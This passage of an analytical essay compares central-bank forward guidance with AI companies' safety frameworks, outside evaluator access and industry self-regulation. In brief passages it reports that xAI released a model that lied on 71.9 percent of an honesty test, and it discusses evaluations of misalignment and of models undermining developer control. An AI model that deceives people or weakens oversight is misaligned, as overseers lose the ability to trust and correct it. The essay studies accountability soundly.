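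When the RBA raised its rate in May 2022, inflation was above the 2 to 3 percent band and the bank judged that its conditions had been met. It had kept to the wording of its guidance on interest rates, but many borrowers thought it had broken its word. The New Daily's *RBA moves to regain public trust after interest rates advice damages reputation* (2022) described public anger over mortgage bills and the bank's admission of "considerable reputational damage". According to Hamilton's *The curious case of RBA forward guidance*, attacks on the bank's credibility strengthened calls for an independent inquiry. The government announced one in July 2022, and the RBA Review (2023) was the first independent and comprehensive review since the bank adopted its current approach in the 1990s. Its remit covered much more than guidance, so the broken expectation was at most one reason for it.

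Other central banks misjudged the timing too. In February 2022 Sweden's central bank still forecast that it would first raise rates in 2024, but it raised them that April. New Zealand's central bank kept a firmer but much shorter commitment, made in March 2020, to hold its rate for at least a year. The Reserve Bank of Australia decided that its guidance would normally be general and cover a short period, though it has not ruled out stronger guidance in another emergency.

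### Why distant promises have less effect than theory predicts

Eggertsson and Woodford's equation implies that, if expected inflation stays the same, a promise to cut rates for a single quarter five years from now raises output today by as much as cutting them today. It also raises output in every quarter in between. Inflation in the model depends on current and expected future output, with each quarter further away counting for 1 percent less. The distant promise therefore raises inflation today about 19 times as much as an immediate cut of the same size, before counting any spending the extra inflation stimulates.

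Del Negro, Giannoni and Patterson (2023), in *The Forward Guidance Puzzle*, used surveys of professional forecasters to measure how guidance changed their expectations. Guidance promising easier policy raised expected output and inflation, but the effects were 28 and 8 times smaller, respectively, than standard models imply.

One possible explanation is that people discount distant promises. Del Negro and colleagues explore this with a "perpetual youth" model, in which everyone faces a constant risk of dying and so gives less weight to events far in the future. If people gave each further quarter 10 percent less weight, a rate cut promised for five years from now would affect output only about 12 percent as much as a cut today.

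The models may also describe a different kind of promise from those central banks have made, because they usually assume that everyone believes the bank completely. A believed promise to hold rates down for years could be a more radical policy change than any in the United States since the Great Depression. On this view, such a promise might have very large effects, but central banks have not made one that people believed. The two explanations suggest different remedies. If people discount the future, a bank should make shorter promises, but if they doubt its word, it needs a stronger way to bind itself.

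### Lessons for AI safety policies

An AI company that uses a test score as its capability threshold takes the same risk the Bank of England took with unemployment. A model may reach the score before anyone thinks it is dangerous. The Bank's commitment ended when unemployment reached 7 percent, whereas a company is supposed to take precautions once a model reaches the threshold. A company that only reconsiders its options at that point has promised very little.

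The Australian case suggests that people will forget the conditions attached to a safety promise. If a company says that it will pause unless its rivals race ahead, many people will remember only the promise to pause. The company may then lose their trust by using the exception, even if it follows its published policy exactly. To prevent this, it has to repeat the exception as often as the promise. Doing so makes the promise less impressive, which is why the Australian bank was reluctant to dwell on its uncertainty.

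Discounting weakens a safety policy from the start, because someone deciding whether to join a lab may care little about what it promises to do with a model that could be years away. The promise then wins the lab less support, and the lab has less to lose by breaking it. A one-year promise like New Zealand's is easier to believe, but it may expire before the lab builds the models that people worry about most.

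People also differ in how much they rely on a promise. In Australia, professional investors had begun to protect themselves by early 2021, while many households still trusted the date in the central bank's guidance. Engineers at rival labs may likewise see early that a company is preparing to abandon a safeguard, but members of the public, who have less information, may keep relying on it.

### Where the comparison breaks down

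A central bank's guidance is subordinate to a legal mandate. The Bank of England's inflation target applied throughout, and two of the three knockouts in its guidance directly served that target. A central bank that departs from its guidance can point to a public goal it did not choose, whereas an AI company that drops a precaution may only be protecting its revenue.

Central banks also have no competitors in the usual sense, so one that keeps its promise does not lose its currency's users to a rival within weeks. Other countries' policies can still put pressure on it. The Reserve Bank of Australia began a general bond-buying program in 2020 partly because almost every other advanced economy had one, and not having one was pushing up Australian yields and the exchange rate. An AI company with a close rival faces this kind of pressure much more directly.

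Financial markets also respond quickly when a central bank changes its wording. In January 2004, as Campbell and colleagues recount, the Fed stopped saying that low rates could last "for a considerable period" and said instead that it could "be patient". Investors took this to mean rates would rise sooner, and prices moved that day. No comparable market puts a price on the chance that an AI company will keep to its safety framework, so a company can weaken a sentence without immediate consequences. Outsiders can also check the unemployment and inflation figures that central banks use, but they usually can't check an AI company's test results.

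Mistakes may also be harder for AI companies to reverse. A company cannot get back the weights of a dangerous model once it has released them, whereas a central bank that keeps rates low for too long can raise them at its next meeting, although the inflation may take years to subside.

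## Reading a policy for what it promises and who can check it

When the Federal Reserve used the word "anticipates" and the Bank of England used "threshold", each bank committed itself to less than many people assumed. AI safety policies need equally close reading, and it helps to read them one clause at a time because a firm promise, a forecast and a hope can appear within a few lines of each other.

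### Seven questions about a clause

1. What triggers the clause? It might be a test score, a described ability or a date. Outsiders can check a date easily, but a phrase like "severe risk" means little unless the policy defines it.
2. Who decides whether the trigger has occurred?
3. What must the company then do, and for how long?
4. Does the verb promise, plan or hope? "Will" and "must" promise. "Expect" and "intend" forecast, as Delphic guidance does, while "aim", "may" and "could" leave the company free to do nothing.
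5. What excuses the company from acting? The excuse may be in a different part of the document from the promise.
6. Who can change the clause, and how much notice must they give?
7. Who outside the company could see a breach?

A clause can fail on any one of these. If a chief executive decides whether a model has crossed a threshold, a promise to halt development depends on that person's judgment, however firmly the promise is worded.

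### OpenAI's promise to halt development

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which the company began rewriting in August 2026, has a clause on cyberattacks that looks strong. If a model reaches the Critical threshold, OpenAI is to "halt further development" until it specifies safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard.

A model reaches the threshold if, equipped with tools, it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help. It also reaches the threshold if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a broad goal. These criteria are fairly specific, but no test score alone determines whether a model meets them, because OpenAI combines test results with "holistic judgment" of all the evidence. The framework defines severe harm as thousands of people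 dead or gravely injured or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, far above the 50 deaths or $1 billion in OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework.

The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, has the final say over the Safety Advisory Group's findings. That person also appoints the group's members for one-year terms and can decide without consulting them. The board can reverse a decision.

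The halt lasts only until OpenAI has *specified* adequate safeguards. Read literally, this wording lets the company end the halt by writing a standard, before building anything that meets it. Elsewhere the framework closes this gap by requiring safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk while development continues, but it does not define how much remaining risk is acceptable. A critique in the AI Lab Watch newsletter, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, concluded for this reason that the document "isn't much of a commitment", although it described the new version as clearer than the old one.

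The fourth question separates this clause from a nearby sentence in which OpenAI expected to update the framework before any model reached a Critical level. In September 2026, OpenAI judged that Astra had reached that level before it had finished rewriting the framework. Its forecast was wrong, but it had not broken a promise. Readers who treat every sentence in a framework as a promise will see breaches where none occurred. Unclear wording can also give both sides a plausible argument, as in the 2026 dispute over OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex model.

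Outsiders would find it hard to tell whether OpenAI had broken the clause requiring it to halt development. OpenAI promises to publish test results and its reasons for major releases, though it may redact or summarize them. But a model developed in violation of the clause might be months from release, and until then outsiders would depend on an employee or OpenAI itself to tell them.

### What OpenAI may do if a rival is less careful

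OpenAI's framework also contains a competitor-contingent commitment. If another developer releases a model with High or Critical abilities and without comparable safeguards, OpenAI "could adjust" its own requirements. It must first confirm rigorously that this has happened, and it may lower its safeguards only on three conditions:

- OpenAI judges that doing so would not meaningfully increase the overall risk.
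- It publicly acknowledges the change.
- It keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's and shares information to prove it.

The required public acknowledgement places a real constraint on using this escape clause. The other two conditions are weaker than they look. Once a dangerous model is widely available, a second one may add little to the overall risk, so the rival's release makes the risk condition easier to meet. And if the rival has almost no safeguards, OpenAI could remove most of its own and still have more than the rival. Suppose four companies each have safeguards rated 10 on some scale and all adopt this clause. If a fifth releases a similar model with safeguards rated 2, all four could drop to 3 without breaking their policies, provided they judged the extra risk to be small.

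OpenAI can also take rivals into account without using this clause. When the Safety Advisory Group considers whether safeguards are sufficient for a release, it looks at the "baseline risk" from other companies' models. The framework does not require OpenAI to acknowledge this publicly, so a less careful rival could influence the decision without OpenAI having to announce that it had lowered its standards.

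### Google DeepMind and a weaker policy

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (version of 17 April 2026) puts more weight on the decision to release a model. A model reaches the framework's threshold for cyberattacks, one of its Critical Capability Levels, if it helps attackers enough to cause additional expected harm "at severe scale". Google will then release the model to outsiders only after an "appropriate governance function" has reviewed a safety case (a structured argument that the risk is low enough) and found the remaining risk acceptable.

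"Only after" is firm wording, but the framework does not identify the governance function or quantify acceptable risk. Google can also skip the full assessment for low-risk releases, such as those to a few trusted testers. For misuse risks such as cyberattacks, the framework requires these safeguards only for external releases, so Google's staff can keep using and developing a model without them.

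Google may also conclude that releasing a model adds little risk if a rival has already released a similarly capable one with few safeguards, and it does not promise to announce when it relies on this argument. The framework *recommends* a security level for protecting model weights at each threshold. Google may accept a lower level if its protections "match or exceed the level of security applied to other models" with similar abilities. For a model that could fully automate its AI research, Google recommends very strong security but adds that the whole field must adopt it.

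An analysis in the Frontier Risk newsletter, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, welcomed the update's stronger security and its new thresholds for less severe risks, but found the new governance section thin and outside accountability limited.

The table compares these clauses with the framework of Cohere, a Canadian company that sells language models to businesses. The Cohere column describes the framework as of December 2025, based on METR's comparison of twelve frameworks and a scoring study from the same month.

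| Question | OpenAI: halt at Critical cyber ability | Google DeepMind: release after the cyber threshold | Cohere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Ability to attack well-defended systems without human help | Enough help to attackers to add severe expected harm | No capability threshold |
| Who decides | Chief executive or a delegate, on advice; board can reverse | An unnamed "governance function" | Mentions a risk role without describing it in detail |
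| Action | Halt development until OpenAI specifies safeguards | No external release until the remaining risk is acceptable | No stated condition for halting release or development |
| Verb | "Halt" | "Only after" | No promise to halt |
| Excuse | A less careful rival, with public acknowledgement | Rivals' models count in the risk assessment | Needs none |
| Amendment | Company leadership; no notice period | Corporate governance bodies; review at least yearly; no notice period | Provides for updates |
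| Outside view | Published results for major releases, with possible redactions | "Aim to share" unmitigated, material risks with governments | With no threshold, outsiders can hardly identify a breach |

OpenAI makes the stronger promise about development, and only OpenAI commits to saying publicly when it uses an exception based on rivals' actions. Google's promise covers releases, which outsiders can at least see. Cohere's framework requires so little that it is the hardest of the three to violate.

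### What framework scores measure

The December 2025 scoring study comes from SaferAI, a nonprofit that assesses how AI companies manage risk. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) grades twelve frameworks on 65 weighted criteria drawn from practice in AI and in established high-risk industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyzes and reduces risks, and how it organizes its decisions. The study gives supporting quotations, reasoning and a suggested improvement for each of the 780 grades, so a reader can check any grade against the framework's text.

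Anthropic scored highest, at 34 percent, and Cohere lowest, at 8 percent. The median was 18 percent. A company that combined the group's best practice on every criterion would score 54 percent, so most companies could improve a great deal by copying their peers. The widest gap was in governance, where the median was 20 percent and the combined best practice reached 75 percent. Seven companies scored zero on internal audit, and every company scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk it would tolerate.

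Much of the weakness came from vague wording. Most companies used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" when describing major steps like pausing development, and often left unclear who would make the final decision. Several measured their risks against competitors' models, which Stelling and colleagues warn could let standards fall across the industry.

The scores have limits, several of which the researchers acknowledge. Companies may do more or less than they have written down. The grades reward companies for making a commitment, regardless of its quality, and grading involves subjective judgment. Low scores may also be normal for a field much younger than aviation. An average over 65 criteria cannot show whether the one clause that matters in a dispute is firm or will last. Anthropic had the best score in December 2025 and dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally two months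 later.

### What outside evaluators can establish

Scoring a policy's text does not show whether the company follows it. Checking that requires access to the company's tests, records and internal decisions. Anthropic had METR review several of its risk reports before September 2026, when its chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to give outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access. The evaluators would check, among other things, whether the company kept its safety commitments.

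According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), a METR team began receiving that access in October. Anthropic argued that it could not publish everything relevant to safety because some information would help malicious actors and some, such as details of its training, was commercially sensitive. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that six METR employees were working in Anthropic's offices with company equipment. Anthropic cannot veto METR's published conclusions (Boero, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, 2026), but it can require certain redactions. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and narrower rights to publish.

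METR's review of one of Anthropic's risk reports shows what such a check can achieve. Anthropic had argued that, as of July 2026, there was a low risk of its models causing a catastrophe through misalignment (pursuing aims their developers did not intend). METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published on 20 October, agreed as a best guess, but attributed the low risk mainly to the models' limited abilities and less to Anthropic's safeguards or training. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than it appeared from outside.

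METR could therefore test Anthropic's reasoning and correct the public's understanding of the company's monitoring, but it could not show that the models were safe. METR's main reason for agreeing with Anthropic will weaken as the models become more capable.

Two weeks later, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions, disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, and state whether its findings depended on the redacted evidence. It also listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers can see how much is missing, but they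 have to trust METR's interpretation of it, and METR was very uncertain how to interpret some of it.

Access also allowed METR to compare Anthropic's public and private writing. In August, Anthropic's public risk report estimated that AI had sped up the company's research by less than a factor of 2. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic considered it plausible in the private version that the true figure was above 2, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. Readers who had only the public report could not have known that Anthropic was less certain in private.

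Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is too small and too close to the company to do this job. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a research center that also hosts some of them. Gyges doubts that METR would meet the independence standards for an accountant auditing a company. METR's blunt reviews are some evidence that these ties don't silence it. Gyges' other objection, that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it, is harder to answer. METR's access is therefore a voluntary commitment by Anthropic, and the seven questions apply to it as well.

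### OpenAI's narrower version

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, also promised "employee level" access in September. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organizations that would work inside the company: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that the pilot appeared much more restrictive than Altman's promise.

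The terms support that view. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks of access to a few models and selected internal tests, which it says is not comparable to employee-level access. OpenAI approves Transluce's staff and decides whether to grant its requests for more access. OpenAI can also ask for redactions, and Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. This last restriction matters because OpenAI's promise to halt at the Critical threshold applies to models before release. However, Transluce will disclose which requests OpenAI refused and give the unredacted findings to the board committee that oversees safety.

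Apollo Research has a team of six at OpenAI for four months to study whether models try to undermine their developers' control. Its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) stresses Apollo's right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work. OpenAI may ask Apollo to delay publication or redact confidential information, but it may not request redactions simply because a finding is unfavorable. If an OpenAI employee tells Apollo something important, Apollo can publish it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. According to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026), Apollo was warning by 4 December that OpenAI had narrowed the pilot and that Apollo might not be able to reach a definite conclusion.

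In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the choice of evaluators but argued that the pilot did not fulfill Altman's pledge. OpenAI presented the pilot as meeting the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies had pledged to work with outside auditors or evaluators, and did not mention Altman's pledge. When a company says it has kept a commitment, readers may want to check which one. OpenAI and Transluce intend to follow the pilot with broader access in early 2027 but have not settled the details.

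### Anthropic's pledges of 30 November 2026

At the end of November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed new laws for AI developers and described steps Anthropic was already taking. Anthropic had delayed pretraining (the long first stage of training) for its next model by at least six weeks, until January. As an experiment, it would also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research to make later models more capable.

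The training delay does well on several of the seven questions. It does not depend on a trigger or on anyone's judgment about one, because Anthropic had already decided to wait. The action is also clear, though limited, since smaller-scale research continues. But outsiders cannot verify that the delay is six weeks long without knowing the earlier plan it is measured against. They could more easily check that pretraining did not start before January, since they would need only the start date. METR's staff at Anthropic may be able to learn that date. Anthropic treats training information as commercially sensitive, so it might ask METR to redact the details, but it could not veto METR's conclusion.

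The 14-day wait leaves more to interpretation. Someone has to decide when an improved model counts as new and when the 14 days begin. The line between capabilities research and other work is also unclear, since the same model might write code that both safety and capabilities researchers use. Because Anthropic calls the wait an experiment, it could end the practice without breaking its word. Amodei describes the company's measures as steps "which we hope to formalize over time", so the answer to the fourth question is weak for now.

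The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, used a model to estimate how much difference the pledges would make. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) reports these median results, all very uncertain.

| Measure | Estimated delay |
|---|---|
| Six-week pretraining delay | 2–3 days until dangerous capabilities |
| 14-day wait, if kept throughout the period of rapid progress | About 2 weeks until AI fully automates AI research; about 4 weeks until it can do nearly all white-collar work |
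| 60- to 90-day wait, as Amodei proposes for the law | About 2 months and 3.5–5 months, respectively |

The six-week delay has a small estimated effect because Anthropic's other research continues during it. Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates this effect. The 14-day wait has a larger estimated effect because it applies to each new AI model, but that estimate depends on Anthropic continuing an experiment that it has not promised to continue. The figures for the longer wait assume that it starts in January 2027 and covers every incremental improvement, which Lifland calls generous.

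Lifland welcomes the pledges as a step in the right direction and thinks the shorter wait is useful practice for a longer one. But he wants a pause in AI research as soon as possible, followed by an attempt to negotiate an international slowdown. He would rather see limits on the computing power companies devote to AI research than rules that block a model when its safety measures fall behind its abilities. Amodei rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first.

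Amodei justifies acting alone with what he calls a "Race to the Top". He asks recruits who choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down why, and he believes this leads those companies to copy the practice. By that argument, a short delay could be worthwhile if rivals follow, even if it barely slows Anthropic. Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk had backed Amodei's call for a slowdown in September. Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026) that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the legislative plan "regulatory capture", meaning regulation that serves the companies it is supposed to control.

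## Whether reputation has made companies keep voluntary promises

No law requires Anthropic to delay its next training run until January, so whether it keeps its pledge to do so depends largely on what it would lose by breaking it. Chemical manufacturers and companies with climate targets made voluntary promises long before AI companies did, and researchers have checked whether they kept them.

### The chemical industry's Responsible Care program

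In 1984 an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The American chemical industry's reputation was already poor, and most people did not distinguish one company from another. In October 1989 the industry's main trade association adopted a code called Responsible Care, which every member had to accept. The code contained more than 100 management practices but left each company to set its own targets. For example, it called for "ongoing reduction of wastes" without specifying an amount. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Companies assessed their own progress, and by the late 1990s the association had not expelled anyone for falling short.

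King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, compared members of Responsible Care, the chemical industry's voluntary program, with other chemical companies. They used the toxic emissions reports that American plants must file with the government, covering 3,606 plants and about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. Between 130 and 160 of those companies belonged to the program. King and Lenox weighted each chemical by its toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They then compared each plant's emissions with those expected from a plant of its size in the same industry.

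Companies that polluted more than their peers were more likely to join the program, and they did not catch up after joining. After 1990, yearly emissions cuts grew by about 11 percentage points among non-members but only about 2 among members. Members also improved more slowly relative to similar companies, but this difference was small and no longer statistically significant once King and Lenox allowed for fixed differences between companies. They are therefore more confident that the program failed to speed up its members' progress than that it slowed it.

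King and Lenox's models explain only a small part of the variation in emissions, and members may have reported their pollution more accurately. The whole industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the period, and they suggest that the program may have helped by drawing attention to the companies outside it. The program also covers more than pollution, and there is some evidence that membership reduced accidents.

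Critics wanted someone independent to check the members. According to the trade magazine Quality Digest, the law had also come to require most of what the program did, with only 25 percent of the program's requirements going beyond regulation by 2002, compared with 87 percent in 1988. From 2005 every member needed certification by an outside body. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) studied 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found that certification had no discernible effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) studied 1,136 plants over the same years and found no significant effect on accidents. A likely reason is that certifiers had little to enforce, since a company can satisfy an auditor with a waste-reduction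 program that reduces very little waste.

### Climate targets that came due in 2020

Responsible Care's vague goals make it hard to say which members broke their promises. Emissions targets are easier to judge because they have a number and a date. The airline Finnair had a target for 2020, but its financial statements that year did not mention it. Columbia News Service's *How Companies are Shifting Climate Goalposts and Evading Accountability* (2025) reported that Finnair had replaced it with two new targets, for 2025 and 2045.

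Many other companies did something similar. *Limited accountability and awareness of corporate emissions target outcomes* (Jiang, Kim and Lu, 2025) followed 1,041 companies that had reported a 2020 target to CDP, an organization that collects climate disclosures. The study included only major targets, which ran for more than three years and covered at least 80 percent of a company's direct emissions or of the emissions from the energy it bought.

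| Outcome | Companies | Companies that issued a press release about it | Companies whose result reached the news |
|---|---|---|---|
| Met the target | 633 (61%) | 12 | 48 |
| Missed the target | 88 (8%) | 0 | 3 |
| Stopped reporting on the target | 320 (31%) | 0 | 0 |

Some companies that stopped reporting had replaced their target with a more ambitious one. But among the abandoned targets whose results Jiang and colleagues could work out from the company's total emissions, 63 percent would have failed. The pandemic does not explain why these companies stopped reporting, since only 15 percent of them did so in 2020.

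The researchers then looked for penalties in share prices in the three days around the release of the results, the tone of media coverage, environmental ratings, and shareholder proposals. Companies that missed their targets did not do significantly worse on these measures than companies that met them, except that the rating agency MSCI marked down companies that had missed unambitious targets. Yet when companies first announced their targets, their media coverage and ratings had improved.

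The patient lab in the earlier table expected to lose 135 by breaking its promise. If there were only a 3 in 88 chance that anyone would notice, its expected loss would fall below 5, while it would gain 100.

Only a third of the companies that failed to keep their promises admitted it in their sustainability reports, including all three whose failures reached the news. Two of the three, FedEx and Kraft Heinz, had their failures mentioned in a headline. From the day before the article to ten trading days after it, FedEx's shares performed about 4 percent worse than expected and Kraft Heinz's about 6 percent worse. Shareholders of both companies also submitted environmental proposals the next year. Two cases are too few to show that the articles caused the losses or the proposals. If they did, investors punished the companies for disclosing their failures, which gives other companies a reason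 not to disclose theirs.

Sixty-one percent of the companies met their targets, but the study cannot show what they would have done without a target. Success was most common in industries such as health care and finance, which emit relatively little, and least common in energy and materials, where cutting emissions is harder.

### A code with penalties behind it

American nuclear power companies set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. Like the chemical companies, they knew that one bad operator could damage them all. They agreed to let INPO review their plants against common standards. The *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal regulator, says they also gave INPO "ample authority to bring pressure for change".

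According to a presentation published by CSIS, a Washington research institute, INPO's rating of a plant affects the owner's insurance premium and coverage. If a plant does not improve, INPO takes the matter to the company's board, and its pressure can lead to a change of executives or a shutdown. King and Lenox add that INPO twice gave the regulator its assessment of a plant, and the regulator ordered a shutdown in one of those cases.

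In the 1980s a typical nuclear plant had seven automatic emergency shutdowns a year. About thirty years later the typical plant had none, and it produced 91 percent of its maximum output, up from 63 percent. Without a comparison group, we can't separate INPO's effect from that of better equipment or stricter regulation. The improvement is still far more impressive than anything researchers have found for Responsible Care.

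Insurers, directors and the regulator could punish a plant for a bad INPO rating, but the public hardly could, because INPO keeps its reports confidential. The nuclear industry was also unusual in other ways. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill of 2010, a US commission considered whether oil companies could copy INPO. It observed that only 26 utilities owned the country's reactors and that they could not operate without the government's permission, according to World Nuclear News' *Nuclear power a leader in safety*. Regulation also limited competition among the utilities. There are few leading AI companies too, but they compete fiercely.

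King later concluded in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that effective programs draw on pressure from outside groups or the threat of regulation and also need impartial checks. The disappointing results of certification in the chemical industry fit that view if the checks came without enough pressure.

### What AI companies did after promising the White House

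In July 2023 seven AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) broke the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company had a program to detect insider threats. They searched each company's own publications up to the end of 2024 and gave it a 1 on a question if they found enough evidence that it had done what it promised, and a 0 if they did not. Two researchers scored every answer separately and agreed on 76 percent, and the whole team settled the rest.

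OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, followed by Anthropic at 80, Google at 77 and Microsoft at 73. Apple scored lowest, at 13 percent. The average for all sixteen companies was 53 percent.

| Commitment | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google | Apple | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marking AI-made images and audio | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 92 |
| Public reporting on models | 71 | 100 | 86 | 14 | 64 |
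| Research on risks to society | 75 | 50 | 100 | 50 | 55 |
| Sharing safety information | 100 | 100 | 75 | 25 | 53 |
| Testing models by attacking them | 100 | 100 | 67 | 0 | 35 |
| Work on society's greatest challenges | 67 | 0 | 67 | 0 | 35 |
| Rewards for outsiders who report flaws | 100 | 100 | 50 | 0 | 34 |
| Security of model weights | 67 | 67 | 33 | 0 | 23 |

The commitment on images and audio had the best result, but this is somewhat misleading because many companies met it by not making models that produce them. The eight companies that did make such models still averaged 84 percent. The commitment on securing model weights had the lowest average, which is 23 percent in the study's detailed results but 17 percent in its summary because the two treat the software company Palantir differently.

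A company that scored zero may still have kept its promise. Only one of the eight commitments required companies to publish anything, and a company may have good reasons not to describe how it guards its model weights. Scores can also be too high, because Wang and colleagues awarded points for constructive steps even when a company's other actions worked against those steps. Meta earned the point for protecting children through its partnerships with child-safety organizations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

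The scores are therefore best read as a measure of how much evidence companies gave the public. Most companies scored poorly on several of their promises to the US government. The study did not examine whether low scorers lost customers, staff or influence. It also had no scores from before the commitments, so it cannot show how much the companies changed because of them. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies report such changes, for instance six months after making a commitment.

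### xAI's honesty threshold and Google's missing evaluations

Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* describes several releases in which a company seemed to depart from its own policy. The Midas Project, a group that tracks such departures, found these cases.

In August 2025 xAI, the developer of the Grok models, published a framework with an unusually clear rule against deploying any model that lied more than half the time on MASK, a test of honesty. A week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which lied 71.9 percent of the time. xAI argued that the threshold did not apply because the model was designed for coding. Gallagher replies that the risk of losing control of a model is arguably greater when it acts as an agent, as coding models often do. xAI later released Grok 4.1 Thinking, which scored 49 percent, just under the limit.

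xAI released the model despite a numerical threshold it had written only days earlier. The company's defense might have been reasonable if the framework had exempted coding models in advance. Because xAI offered it only afterwards, the defense suggests that the company would decide case by case which models its threshold covered. The Midas Project noticed, but Gallagher reports no penalty, and xAI went on releasing models.

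Google's case is less clear. The company drew criticism in spring 2025 for releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks before publishing the model's safety documentation. A similar dispute followed in February 2026, when Google updated Deep Think, a version of its Gemini 3 model that spends longer on hard problems. Google's framework promised new evaluations after "a material increase in performance", and the update scored 84.6 percent on ARC-AGI-2, a reasoning test on which Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1 percent.

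When the Midas Project asked about them, a spokesperson first said that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro and that the existing evaluations applied. Google then added that further tests had confirmed the model was safe to launch. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with a separate safety report. Gallagher infers that Deep Think had been running on this new model all along.

If Google did run the extra tests, it may have kept its promise to evaluate the model and failed only to tell the public. Outsiders could not tell whether it had run them. There is no sign that the delay hurt Google, and the earlier criticism over Gemini 2.5 Pro evidently did not prevent another dispute within a year.

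### Why broken promises often cost so little

Vague wording helps explain why chemical companies could join Responsible Care without changing much. Wang and colleagues also found some of the White House commitments, such as "protecting children", too broad to judge properly. The climate targets and xAI's threshold were precise, but companies still missed or sidestepped them. Clear wording makes breaches easier to identify, but someone still has to check for them.

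Few people checked whether companies met their climate targets. Companies whose emissions received more media coverage were more likely to meet their targets and less likely to drop them. Scrutiny may have helped, or companies with good results may have attracted more coverage. AI companies receive far more attention than most companies with a climate target, and in xAI's case a watchdog noticed the high score and publicized it, with no visible effect. A lack of scrutiny therefore cannot fully explain why reputation fails to hold companies to their promises.

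The people who notice may also have no reason to act. A programmer who buys a coding model wants working code and may not care how it scored on a test of honesty. None of these studies measured customers' reactions directly, though. Jiang and colleagues looked at investors, the media and rating agencies, but not employees, who may matter more to an AI company.

Companies chose whether to join these programs, which makes all of this evidence harder to interpret. Heavier polluters joined Responsible Care, perhaps because they had more to gain from its good name, so members might have looked worse than non-members even if the program had helped a little. The companies with 2020 climate targets were larger and had better environmental records than others that reported to CDP, but companies that set targets in later years tended to have worse records. Jiang and colleagues suspect that some of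 these later companies had seen that missing a target had few consequences. The first seven companies to sign the White House commitments scored 69 percent on average, and the eight that signed two months later scored 45 percent. Wang and colleagues think the first group's practices probably fitted the commitments better from the start. If so, the group's high scores are evidence of which companies signed early, but little evidence of whether signing changed them.

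### How a promise can work without an outside penalty

A promise can also change a company from within, even if nobody outside would punish a breach. To test its models for dangerous abilities, a company has to hire qualified people, fund their work and set aside time before each release. Those people then have a reason to defend the work. Supporters of Responsible Care expected similar effects, according to King and Lenox. They thought executives would be embarrassed to report poor results to their peers, staff would come to see safety as part of their job, and companies would learn useful methods from one another.

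These effects did not show up in the chemical industry's average emissions, but other studies provide better evidence for them. Toffel and Short, in *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*, studied industrial facilities that had committed to police their own compliance with environmental rules. On average, these facilities later had fewer abnormal events that released toxic pollution, though the improvement was clear only among those that already had clean compliance records. A study of 16 chemical plants, which King and Lenox cite, likewise found that Responsible Care most influenced companies that already had some kind of environmental program.

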